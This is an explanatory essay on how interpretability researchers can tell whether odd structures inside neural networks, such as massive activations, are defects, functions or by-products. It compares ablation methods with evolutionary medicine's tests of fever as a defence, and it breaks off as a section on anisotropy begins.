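# Defect or Function? How to Judge Odd Structures Found Inside Neural Networks

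## The question, and the parts of a network it concerns

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings come from training on data, and no programmer decides what each inner part will do. Researchers regularly find structures inside networks that look like mistakes, such as single values thousands of times larger than their neighbours, or attention directed at a token that carries no information. Some researchers treat these structures as flaws and try to remove them, partly because extreme values make a model harder to run efficiently. Others argue that the structures do a job the network needs.

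One case shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined LLaMA2-7B, a language model with seven billion adjustable numbers that Meta released in 2023. For a short sentence, each layer of the model outputs about 40,000 activations, which are numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. Their median size was about 0.2. At most four were enormous, the largest around 2,600, and these few barely changed from one text to the next. The model depends on them, even though they look like waste. Setting them to zero at a single layer raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, from 5.47 to infinity. Its average accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%.

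The same group then trained a much smaller model, GPT-2, with an extra learned term in its attention layers. It never formed the giant values and performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found something similar at seven billion parameters. Their standard model had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1, while a version with a small gate added to its attention output had a largest activation of 202 and a perplexity of 10.0. So although deleting the giant values ruins a trained model, a model that hardly develops them during training performs just as well.

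### What happens inside a transformer

All of these models are transformers, the design behind nearly every current language model. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In many models, the text begins with a BOS token, a marker that carries no content. Transformers for images work the same way, but their tokens are small square patches of the picture.

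Each token's vector then passes through a stack of blocks. A block adds its output to the vector and does not overwrite it, so the vector is a running total. This running total is the residual stream. Whatever an early block adds stays in it until a later block cancels it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\text{norm}(h))$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector, $F$ is the block, and "norm" is normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size before the block reads it. Engineers call this arrangement pre-norm. The Llama models use a version called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length and multiplies by the square root of the number of coordinates, $d$:

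$$\text{norm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

One large coordinate therefore shrinks all the others. For example, normalisation turns the vector (1, 1, 1, 1000) into roughly (0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 2). The first three values end up close to zero only because the fourth is so large.

Blocks come in two kinds. An attention block moves information between tokens, and it consists of many attention heads working in parallel. For each token $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and for that token and every earlier one, $j$, it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The match between query and key gives a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of these vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

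$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} p_{ij}\, v_j$$

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Softmax weights are always positive and always sum to one, so a head has no direct way to attend to nothing, even when no token is relevant.

The other kind, the feed-forward block, works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, passes the results through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original size. People usually call the intermediate values the "neurons" of a transformer. After the last block, the model converts each token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

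Training adjusts the weights, the numbers in all these matrices. The loss $L$ is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is $e^{L}$. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

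$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ for the step size. The procedure has no preference for tidy solutions. A structure can grow because it lowers the loss, or because it comes along with something else that does. It can also outlast its usefulness if removing it would bring little gain.

### Four possible verdicts

An odd structure might be a defect, which makes the network worse at something and does nothing useful in return. It might be a working part. Some working parts are defences, which are responses that have drawbacks but protect against a particular threat or solve a particular problem, as fever does in an infected animal. The structure might also be a by-product of something else, with no function of its own, or a vestige, which had a function earlier in training but no longer does.

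The last two are easy to overlook, because a plausible story about what a structure is for usually comes to mind. Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) compares such stories to the fables about how the leopard got its spots. Saphra argues that some structures in a network may be leftovers, like the human tailbone, and others may be side effects of the process that built it, like junk DNA. Leftovers are plausible because early training differs a lot from late training (a language model at first predicts from little more than the last few words). Certain neurons in image classifiers may be leftovers of this kind.

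The same structure can also be a defect by one measure and useful by another. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) discusses Google's Gemma 3 models, in which some activations exceed 65,536, the ceiling of a common 16-bit number format. They become infinities in that format, which is a defect for anyone who wants to run the model in it. Yet setting the extreme values to zero in the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 made it much worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.88 to 172.

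### Two senses of "function"

Whether a structure "has a function" depends on what "function" means, and philosophers of biology have argued about that for half a century. Two of their definitions apply fairly well to neural networks.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defines a part's function by what the part does now, regardless of how it came to be there. The function is what the part contributes to whichever capacity of the system is under study. Hearts pump blood, which contributes to the body's ability to deliver oxygen, so pumping is a function of the heart. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) observes, this definition is permissive enough to let a part have a function in producing disease or death, if that is the capacity under study. Some philosophers like this, while others think the definition has moved too far from what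 biologists do.

The rival answer defines a part's function by its history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander reworked the idea in terms of natural selection. On their view, a part's function is the effect that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so helps explain why the part exists today.

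The two senses of function often agree, but not about broken parts. A heart with a hole in its wall may fail to circulate enough blood to sustain life. On Cummins's account it lacks that function, while on the historical account it has the function but fails to perform it. Similarly, Millikan (2021) holds in *Biofunctions* that a deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing. The two senses can also disagree about healthy parts. Feathers may have spread at first through their role in mating displays and only later become useful for flight. At that point they would have had a present role in flight but no history of selection for it. A vestige has a history of selection but no present role. Millikan considers both notions useful as long as nobody confuses them, and that seems right for networks too.

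*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explicitly applies the selection account of function to neural networks. It treats training as a form of artificial selection and takes the function of a configuration of weights to be its role in lowering the loss. The analogy is imperfect because natural selection works on a population in which variants compete and leave copies, while gradient descent adjusts a single network. Millikan's definition requires both copying and competitors. A similar problem arises in biology for things an animal acquires within its own lifetime, such as a new antibody, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Justin Garson that replaces reproduction with "differential retention". Under this looser definition, a structure in a network has a selected function if gradient descent built it up or kept it because of some effect it had on the loss.

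The two senses require different evidence. An experimenter can find out what a part does now by interfering with the finished network, but finding out why it is there requires looking at the network as it trains. Saphra recommends repeating any analysis of a finished model on copies saved during training.

### Removing a part, and what to put in its place

Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a network to see what changes. The rest of the network still uses that part's output, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the activation's average over many inputs, and resampling ablation uses the activation's value on another input picked at random.

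We can write an activation on input $x$ as $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average and $\delta(x)$ is its deviation from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Like mean ablation, resampling keeps whatever is constant across inputs.

A toy network shows the difference. It has a signal $s$ that carries the answer and an activation $a$ that is always near 10. The network adds the two, subtracts 10, and answers "yes" if the total is positive.

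| Input | Signal s | Activation a | Total, intact | Total, a set to 0 | Total, a set to its mean (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | 10.1 | +0.7 | −9.4 | +0.6 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 9.9 | −0.5 | −10.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | +0.8 | 10.0 | +0.8 | −9.2 | +0.8 |
| 4 | −0.7 | 10.0 | −0.7 | −10.7 | −0.7 |

After zero ablation, the network answers "no" to every input and gets half of them wrong, which makes the activation look essential. Mean ablation makes it look unused, because every answer is still right. Resampling gives the same result as mean ablation, since swapping values between inputs changes a total by at most 0.2. These results are consistent because the network relies on the constant 10 and doesn't use the small variation around it.

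LLaMA-2-7B behaves like the toy. Its largest activation averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and when Sun, Chen and colleagues set the giant values to their means, perplexity stayed at 5.47. Not every model with giant values behaves this way. Owen and colleagues ran both interventions on a wide range of models. In their set-up, zeroing the giant values raised LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity from 5.13 to 8,977, but raised the twelve-billion-parameter Gemma 3's only from 5.49 to 5.52. They found no clear indicator of which models would collapse.

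Mean ablation can also be the more damaging method. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the two in convolutional networks, an older design for images, and found zeroing significantly less damaging. This is probably because many units in such networks output zero on most inputs, so zero is a normal value for them and their average is a value they rarely take. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that the zero point is generally arbitrary. If you add 10 to an activation on every input and subtract it at the next step, the network computes exactly what it did before, but setting that activation to zero now has a different effect.

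The bigger worry is that ablation may put the network in a state that never occurred in training. In the invented vector (1, 1, 1, 1000), normalisation shrank the ordinary values to 0.002. If the 1000 is set to zero, those three values become about 1.15, nearly 600 times larger. Later blocks never received such inputs in training, so their outputs may be nonsense for reasons unrelated to any function the missing value had. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours resampling because the replacement value occurs naturally. But a value taken from one input can still be inconsistent with everything else the network has computed about another.

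In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call these two kinds of harm "deletion" and "spoofing". Deletion is the loss of information the part carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or in a way it never treated any training input. To keep spoofing low, they replace the part's output with the constant that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. They tested it on GPT-2 completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation and 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation. None of these methods leaves any information about the input in the ablated part, so the extra damage has to come from spoofing. For a typical component on this task, most of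 the damage from zero ablation was therefore caused by using zero as the replacement.

Optimal ablation can also miss a structure's importance. In the toy network, the optimal constant would be close to 10, and substituting it would cause almost no damage. This result correctly shows that the structure carries little information, but not that the network fails without a constant there. For structures that hardly vary between inputs, zero and mean ablation together are more informative than any single method.

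Any ablation also needs a comparison, because removing almost anything costs a network some capacity. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits, small sets of components that seem responsible for a task. They compared removing a circuit with removing a random set of other components, equal in number and of the same types, and scored the difference:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

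If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, the result is 0.5. Without the control, the ten-point drop that any removal causes would count as evidence about the circuit. A high score still does not show that the parts are specific to the task. One standard method finds circuits made of heads and whole feed-forward blocks. When it was used across six tasks and five models, removing a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did.

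Sun, Chen and colleagues ran such a control on LLaMA2-7B. They zeroed an equal number of median-sized activations and saw no drop in performance. This rules out the possibility that zeroing any four values would break the model. But the control is a weak match, because zeroing a value of 0.2 barely changes the vector, while zeroing one of 2,600 changes it drastically. A closer match isn't possible because the model has no other activations that large. The mean ablation is more convincing evidence about what the values do.

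### Dependence and necessity

An ablation of a finished network, however careful, can show only dependence, meaning that the trained network gets worse without the structure. Necessity is the stronger claim that no network of the given design can do as well without it. (Li and Subramani call their score "necessity", but it measures dependence.) In the toy network, the answers depend on the activation near 10 only because a later step subtracts 10. A network trained without that step would not need the activation.

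Cummins made much the same point about organs. The heart's function is to pump blood, but circulation doesn't require a heart, because surgeons can put in an artificial pump. The left kidney's function is to remove waste, but a healthy person with a good right kidney can do without it. So if removing a part does no damage, that proves little about whether the part had a function, since something else may have taken over its work. Networks sometimes compensate for missing parts too.

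To test whether a structure is necessary, researchers use a retraining ablation, in which they train a new network under conditions that keep the structure from forming. If the new network performs as well without it, the structure is not necessary, at least for the design, size and measure of performance in the experiment. Researchers refuted the necessity of giant activations this way with the retrained GPT-2 and the gated seven-billion-parameter model. Failed attempts, however many, cannot prove that a structure is necessary, because an untried method might work.

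A success does not show that the job was unnecessary. Both groups gave their networks a new part, a learned bias in one case and a gate in the other, and that part may have taken over the job. The original structure would then have been a working part, and the odd thing would be the design, which lacked such a part and left the network to form one during training.

An experiment is harder to interpret when the model gets worse. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced each feed-forward block with a single linear layer, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 688 and perplexity rose from 10.1 to 12.5. This doesn't show that the network needs its giant values, because the change also removed the blocks' nonlinearity, which would probably hurt a model whatever happened to its largest activations. The gated model had even smaller values, and its performance did not suffer.

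## Fever: how evolutionary medicine tells a defence from a defect

Doctors had to tell defects from defences long before anyone trained a neural network. A fever makes a person hot, shivery and uncomfortable, and their body uses extra oxygen. There is good evidence that the heat helps the body fight infection, but many doctors and parents treat fever as a malfunction. Evolutionary medicine, which the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and the biologist George Williams helped to found in the early 1990s, studies why natural selection has left bodies prone to illness.

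Nesse has since repeatedly warned against two opposite mistakes. One is the "clinician's illusion", which Nesse (2006) describes in *Darwinian medicine and mental disorders* as the tendency to mistake defences for abnormalities. The other is to assume that diseases themselves must be useful. Nesse (2016) insists in *What is Evolutionary Medicine?* that pneumonia, epilepsy and cancer are not useful. The trait that needs an evolutionary explanation is usually one that nearly everyone shares, such as the capacity to run a fever.

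### Six reasons why bodies are vulnerable

Nesse and Williams sorted the explanations into six groups. Two of them concern how slowly natural selection works. Bodies may live in an environment they did not evolve in. For example, short sight is rare among people who have never been to school but affects about 30% of modern populations. Pathogens also evolve far faster than the bodies they infect.

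Two more reasons, constraints and trade-offs, would remain even if selection had unlimited time. Constraints arise because evolution can only modify what already exists, which is why the nerves and blood vessels of the human eye lie in front of its light receptors. Trade-offs arise because improving one trait can worsen another. Stronger bones would be heavier and less flexible, and a less acidic stomach would let in more infections.

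The remaining two are often mistaken for flaws. One is a trait that spreads because it increases reproduction, even if it damages health. A male elephant seal, for example, defends a patch of beach for a whole mating season without feeding, loses hundreds of pounds, and seldom recovers enough to win again. The other is a defence such as fever, pain or cough, which is unpleasant and can strain the body but also protects it. Nesse later expanded the list to seven reasons and then to ten, and told the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, in *Why Did Evolution Leave Us Vulnerable to Mental Disorders?*, that defences don't strictly belong on it. But the systems that control defences do fail, and chronic pain is one result.

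Several of these reasons can apply to the same trait. Modern living contributes a lot to artery disease, but a trade-off probably contributes too, because an artery lining that reacts strongly to infection is also more prone to build up plaque. So evidence for one explanation doesn't rule out the others, and a structure in a network could likewise have both a function and a defect.

### How to test a proposed defence

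Nesse (2011), in *Ten questions for evolutionary studies of disease vulnerability*, collects the methods that biologists use to test such explanations. Five of them matter most for defences:

- Block the trait and see whether the animal does worse.
- Augment the trait and see whether the animal does better.
- Check whether the trait switches on in response to cues of the danger it supposedly protects against.
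- Compare species, or individuals, that face the danger to different degrees.
- Check whether the details of the trait fit the proposed function.

To establish that a response is a defence, Nesse would start by showing that it protects the organism and that its controls respond to the right danger. Researchers have tried all five methods on fever.

### The thermostat, the lizards and the tadpoles

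In a fever, the body raises its set-point, the temperature it tries to maintain, as Wrotek, LeGrand and colleagues (2020) explain in *Let fever do its job*. This differs from heat stroke, in which the body gets hotter than its set-point. Immune cells that encounter a pathogen release signalling molecules, including prostaglandin E2, which raises the set-point in a part of the brain called the hypothalamus. The patient feels cold and shivers until the body reaches the new set-point, and later feels hot and sweats when the set-point comes back down.

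Nesse counts the raised set-point as evidence that fever has a function. If the heat came directly from a faster metabolism, it would look like a by-product. But the body works to get hot and then holds the higher temperature, which is harder to explain if the heat is incidental. This isn't proof, since a control system can also activate for no good reason, as in a panic attack.

The best-known experiments used the desert iguana, a lizard that controls its temperature by moving between warm and cool places. Vaughn, Bernheim and Kluger reported in *Fever in the Lizard Dipsosaurus dorsalis* (1974) that it keeps itself close to 38.5°C in a chamber with a temperature gradient. After an injection of bacteria, it moves somewhere warmer and its temperature rises by about 2°C. Because the lizard's temperature depends on its surroundings, researchers can control an infected animal's temperature without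 a drug.

In *Fever and survival* (1975), Kluger and colleagues infected lizards with live bacteria and kept some at a neutral 38°C, some at 34 or 36°C, and some at 40 or 42°C. This blocked the fever in some animals and supplied it in others. A higher temperature significantly increased survival. The comparison between 38°C and 40°C is the most informative, because a lizard at 34°C not only lacks a fever but is also colder than normal, which could harm it for other reasons.

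A year later, Bernheim and Kluger (1976), in *Fever*, used a drug to block the response instead. They gave twelve lizards identical injections of bacteria and a non-toxic dose of sodium salicylate, a relative of aspirin. Five still warmed up by at least 0.6°C, and all five survived the week. The other seven developed no fever and died within three days. If fever had nothing to do with survival, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 792. But the experimenters did not choose which lizards developed a fever, so the seven that died may have been sicker to begin with. The 1975 experiment does not have this weakness because the experimenters set the temperatures.

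Comparisons between species support the same conclusion. Reptiles, fish and amphibians all seek warmth when infected, and so do shrimp, according to *Shrimp (Penaeus vannamei) survive white spot syndrome virus infection by behavioral fever*. An infection that heat would not help against provides a more demanding test. *Experimental evidence for behavioural cooling as a response to virus infection* (2026) describes tadpoles of the agile frog infected with a virus that multiplies well at high temperatures. All the tadpoles moved to cooler places over five days, but the infected ones did so faster, and those with heavier infections preferred cooler water. Tadpoles confined to cool water had lighter infections than those free to choose. If sick animals sought warmth regardless of the infection, these tadpoles should have moved to warmer places.

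The details of fever also fit the proposed function reasonably well. Tilanus and Villamil (2025), in *Fever in Sepsis Revisited*, point out that the growth of the bacteria behind most human infections peaks and then breaks down at around 40°C. In rabbits with meningitis, the bacteria grew more slowly the hotter the rabbit was. Several kinds of immune cell also work better at fever temperatures.

Doctors have used fever as a treatment. Julius Wagner-Jauregg won the 1927 Nobel Prize for infecting syphilis patients with malaria, which slowed an otherwise fatal disease. This is weaker evidence than the lizard experiments, because malaria does much more to the body than raise its temperature.

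### What happens when people take fever medicine

The human trials are less clear and show how hard a blocking experiment can be to interpret. Doran, Angelis and colleagues (1989), in *Acetaminophen*, ran a randomised, double-blind trial in children aged 1 to 12 with chickenpox. For four days, 37 children received acetaminophen (also called paracetamol) four times a day, and 31 received a placebo. All the spots had scabbed over after 6.7 days in the treated children and 5.6 days in the placebo group. The treated children also had worse itching on day 4, though they were more active on day 2.

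This trial is weak evidence that treating a fever prolongs an illness, though people often cite it as proof. The standard deviations were about 2.4 days, so the uncertainty on the 1.1-day difference is roughly plus or minus 1.2 days. The trial also measured the time until the last new spots and until full healing, and reported no significant difference in either.

Trials in adults have been much larger. Young and colleagues (2015), in *Acetaminophen for Fever in Critically Ill Patients with Suspected Infection*, randomly assigned 700 intensive-care patients with fever to acetaminophen or a placebo every six hours. The two groups spent about the same number of days alive and out of intensive care. By day 90, 15.9% of the patients given acetaminophen had died, compared with 16.6% of those given the placebo.

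Reviews that pool such trials mostly agree:

| Review | Trials and patients | Effect of treatment on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang (2015) | 6 trials, 819 patients with sepsis | Odds ratio 1.02 (0.50 to 2.05) |
| Sakkat and colleagues (2021) | 13 trials, 1,963 critically ill patients | Risk ratio 1.03 (0.79 to 1.35) |
| Japanese sepsis guideline (2024) | 4 trials, 1,236 patients with sepsis | 43 more per 1,000 (48 fewer to 174 more) |

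The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. All of them include zero effect, but they are also wide enough to include substantial benefit or harm. Zhang (2015), in *Antipyretic Therapy in Critically Ill Patients with Established Sepsis*, calculated that settling the question would take about 2,582 patients, three times as many as the trials had enrolled by then. A larger review in the BMJ by Holgersson and colleagues (2022) covered 42 studies and more than 5,000 adults, not all of whom had infections, as NB Medical reports in *Feeding a fever*. It found that treating fever prevented neither deaths nor serious complications, according to a summary by Ovtcharenko and Oczkowski (2022), *In hospitalized adults with fever, fever therapy does not reduce mortality*. Given the same uncertainty, *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock 2024* suggest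 not treating the fever.

Fever medicine doesn't improve survival in critically ill adults, but it doesn't clearly harm them either. The lack of clear harm seems to conflict with the view that fever protects, though there are several ways to reconcile the two.

In the trials that Sakkat and colleagues reviewed in *Temperature control in critically ill patients with fever* (2021), treatment lowered fever only slightly. Treated patients were on average 0.41°C cooler than the other patients, while the groups of lizards in Kluger's work differed by 2°C or more. We can learn little about a trait from a blocking experiment that leaves most of it in place.

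The drugs also relieve pain, which is probably why patients feel better after taking them, as Best and Schwartz (2014) argue in *Fever*. Some of them also slow the growth of bacteria directly. These effects could hide any harm from losing the fever.

Intensive-care patients also receive antibiotics and constant support, which the lizards did not, so a defence that determines whether an untreated animal lives may matter little in a hospital.

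Physical cooling lowers temperature more than drugs do, but trials of it have had conflicting results. In one trial described by Tilanus and Villamil, external cooling to a normal temperature for 48 hours reduced deaths within 14 days among patients in septic shock. In another, described by Wrotek and colleagues, investigators cooled such patients below normal and stopped the trial after 436 of a planned 560 patients because the cooled group seemed to be dying more often. The trials tested different interventions, since cooling below normal not only removes the fever but also puts the body into a new abnormal state, much as zero ablation can do to a network.

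Nesse adds that blocking a defence may do no visible harm because the body has redundant defences. If fever is one of several ways to slow an infection, the others may be enough. This is a reasonable explanation, but if it is used whenever blocking fever does no harm, no result could count against the hypothesis that fever is useful. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating in advance where the harm should appear, or by blocking the other defences as well.

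### Why a sound alarm is usually wrong

Harmless blocking has another explanation, which doesn't depend on backups at all. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, starts from the fact that a defence has to respond before the danger is certain. Suppose a response costs $C_R$, the danger would cost $C_D$, the response gives complete protection, and the probability of danger is $p$. Responding costs $C_R$ whether or not the danger is real. Doing nothing costs $C_D$ with probability $p$, so on average it costs $p\,C_D$. It is therefore better to respond when

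$$p\,C_D > C_R, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C_R}{C_D}$$

If the response prevents only part of the harm, the part it prevents replaces $C_D$. With a response that costs 1 and prevents a harm of 100, the threshold is 1%. At exactly that threshold, 99 out of 100 responses are false alarms. (Nesse's example is fleeing from a noise that may be a lion, at a cost of 100 calories against 10,000.) Stronger cues produce fewer false alarms, so the overall share depends on the mix of cues an animal meets. Here is an invented mix with the same costs:

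| Cue | Occasions | Chance of danger | Cost if the animal always responds | Cost if it never responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 1,000 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 500 |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Strong | 100 | 30% | 100 | 3,000 |

The best policy is to ignore faint cues and respond to the other two kinds. Only 50 of the resulting 1,100 responses are to real dangers, so 95% are false alarms, and the total loss is 1,600. If an animal responded only to strong cues, 70% of its responses would be false alarms, but its total loss would be 2,600.

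An observer who counted the first animal's false alarms would conclude that its alarm was badly broken, and one who switched the alarm off might conclude that it was useless. If someone blocked the response on 50 occasions with moderate cues, there would be a 36% chance that none of them involved a real danger, and in that case the animal would seem better off without its defence. This helps explain why people can usually take drugs for fever or cough safely. The exceptions can be severe. For example, suppressing a cough too much after surgery can lead to pneumonia.

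The principle doesn't show that every overreaction is sound. Whether a particular one is sound depends on the actual harms and probabilities, which someone has to measure. Defences do sometimes overshoot. *Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19* notes that drugs that alter immune responses have mostly been useless or harmful in sepsis and severe viral infections, except for corticosteroids in severe adult COVID-19.

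### Functions that did not survive testing

Some proposed functions have failed. Menstruation seems wasteful, so it is natural to look for a benefit. Margie Profet proposed in 1993 that it clears pathogens out of the reproductive tract, and many features of menstruation seemed to fit. Beverly Strassmann argued in 1996 that menstruation is more likely to increase the number of pathogens there than to reduce it, and that shedding the lining of the womb takes less energy than maintaining it all the time. Nesse regards Profet's proposal as refuted.

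The other case is vomiting during acute glaucoma, when pressure in the eye rises suddenly. One author proposed in 2008 that the vomiting is an adaptation that lowers the pressure by removing salt from the body. Nesse and his colleague Pasca objected that there is no evidence that vomiting lowers eye pressure. A rare disorder of adult life is also unlikely to have shaped such a specific response. More likely, the glaucoma happens to trigger a general vomiting mechanism that exists for other reasons.

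Both hypotheses started from a plausible fit between form and function, but neither survived a check of whether the trait produced the proposed benefit. The glaucoma case also raises the question of whether the problem was common and serious enough in the past for selection to act on it.

### The argument over adaptive storytelling

The most famous attack on this kind of reasoning is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces inevitably left where a dome rests on arches. In St Mark's in Venice they hold mosaics that fit them so well that a visitor might suppose the architect made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of a similar mistake. They said these biologists divided an animal into traits, invented a use for each, and replaced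 any explanation that failed with another of the same kind, while rarely considering by-products, constraints or chance.

The first part of Nesse's reply is that the attack went too far and left many people believing that any study of adaptation is mere storytelling. Nesse calls this just as wrong as finding a use for everything. He thinks general debates about adaptation help very little, and recommends taking a specific trait, listing every possible explanation, and testing them one by one. Some functional explanations do well when tested this way. Human milk, for example, contains complex sugars that babies cannot digest, which looks like a waste of calories. Helpful gut bacteria can use these sugars but harmful bacteria can't, and mothers make most of them immediately after birth, when the baby's gut is first acquiring its bacteria.

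Nesse also conceded to Aftab that decades of teaching had shown him how readily people attribute functions to almost everything, even after being told not to. He begins every semester with examples of wild adaptive explanations and a warning not to imitate them, yet still receives term papers on the advantages of schizophrenia or anorexia.

Gould and Lewontin seem right about the temptation and Nesse about the remedy. "By-product" should therefore be one of the hypotheses from the start, with its own predictions, rather than the conclusion left over when every story about function has failed. Assuming by default that a trait has no function is no safer. Biologists long assumed that apes lost the ability to make vitamin C simply because fruit supplied enough of it. That may be true, but because they assumed it, they left the possible advantages of the loss largely unexamined.

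### The same tests on a network

Each of the five tests has a counterpart for an odd structure in a neural network:

| Test | With fever | With a network | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Keep an infected lizard at its normal temperature | Ablate the structure and compare with a matched control | Other parts compensate, or the replacement value does the damage |
| Augment | Warm an infected lizard | Strengthen the structure, or add it to a network that lacks it | Any large change can disrupt a network |
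| Cues | See whether infection raises the set-point | Vary the problem the structure supposedly solves, and see whether the structure grows and shrinks with it | A structure that is always present may show no variation |
| Comparison | Compare species and pathogens | Compare models whose designs do and do not have the problem | The models may differ in other ways too |
| Form | Compare fever temperatures with the limits of bacterial growth | Work out from the weights what the structure does to later computations | A good fit can be a coincidence |

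The human fever trials suggest two precautions. One is to measure how much of the structure an ablation removed, just as Sakkat and colleagues reported the 0.41°C. The other is to find or construct test inputs that contain the proposed threat and score them separately. If a structure protects against something rare, ordinary text will mostly not contain the threat, so removing the structure may barely change the average score, or may even improve it.

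The test of cues should be used more often, because it can tell a defence from a by-product when blocking cannot. If a structure keeps a network stable on long texts, for example, it should become stronger or matter more as texts get longer. If it is the same size and matters equally at every length, the claim that it is a defence is doubtful, even if removing it ruins the model.

The glaucoma argument also applies to neural networks. If a structure reduces a language model's loss by 2 on one token in a million, it lowers the average loss by only 0.000002, so gradient descent favours it very weakly. Anyone who proposes a function for a structure should be able to estimate how often the problem it solves came up in training and how much the structure would have reduced the loss each time.

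*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) borrows from medicine more broadly, proposing a discipline for diagnosing and treating AI models, with fifteen subfields, an open-source scanning tool and named conditions such as "Shell Drift Syndrome". Jeong says that much of this is untested and that the treatment framework is entirely theoretical. The proposal lists "activation saturation" and "representation collapse" among problems of a model's "internal integrity". Such a list invites the clinician's illusion, because it classes a structure as a problem before anyone has tested whether it does something useful.

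### Where the comparison breaks down

Fever uses energy and oxygen in every animal that has one. If it brought no benefit, selection would probably have weakened it, so its survival in so many species is itself a reason to suspect one. The same reasoning is much weaker for a neural network, because gradient descent does not select among competing individuals. A network performs the same multiplications whether an activation is 0.2 or 2,600, so training works against an odd structure only if it raises the loss or the training recipe penalises it in some other way. A useless structure can therefore survive training.

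Comparing models can also give weaker evidence than comparing species. The white coats of polar bears and arctic hares are good evidence that white fur serves as camouflage because the two animals evolved it separately. Language models from different companies often share most of their design and much of their training data, so finding the same structure in ten of them may be little more informative than finding it in one.

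In other respects networks are far easier to study. Doran's group had to compare one group of children with another, and natural variation between the children was almost large enough to hide the result. An experimenter can run the same network on the same text with and without a structure, so that the only difference is the ablation. Retraining ablations have no counterpart in biology, since nobody can rerun the evolution of mammals without fever. They are especially useful in the argument over by-products. If a structure disappears when someone changes the design feature that supposedly causes it, and performance stays the same, that is direct evidence that the structure is a by-product, which Gould and Lewontin could not get for biological traits.

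Networks also differ from bodies in having designers. If an odd structure makes up for something the design lacks, as the giant activations in LLaMA2-7B may do, the closest of Nesse's categories is a constraint. Engineers can remove such a constraint, which evolution often can't do.

The last difficulty is deciding who benefits. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, and Nesse stresses that this often harms health and happiness. The elephant seal's fast, for example, helps spread its genes but harms the seal. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, which may not suit the people who run the model. They may want it to run in a 16-bit number format, which Gemma 3's largest activations overflow, or to behave well on texts unlike its training data.

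A 2023 guideline for intensive care, quoted by Tilanus and Villamil, suggests that doctors should not routinely give drugs just to lower a fever, but may use them for patients who want the comfort. A doctor can believe that a fever is a defence and still treat it. Engineers can likewise accept that a structure is useful and still prefer a model without it, once they know what the model would lose and whether something else can do the same work.

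## Anisotropy: representations crowded into a few directions

The vectors inside a language model have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but most of their variance usually lies in a few directions. Researchers call such a set of vectors anisotropic, and a set with equal variance in every direction isotropic. For several years, most researchers writing about anisotropy in language models treated it as a flaw, and many proposed ways to remove it. Much of their evidence depended on a measure that can be high even for a perfectly isotropic set.

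This research deals with two kinds of vectors, and a result for one may not hold for the other. Hidden states are the vectors in the residual stream, and they vary with the input text. The unembedding matrix contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and these vectors stay fixed after training. At the last step, the model uses this matrix to turn a hidden state into a score for every token that could come next.

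### How anisotropy came to look like a flaw

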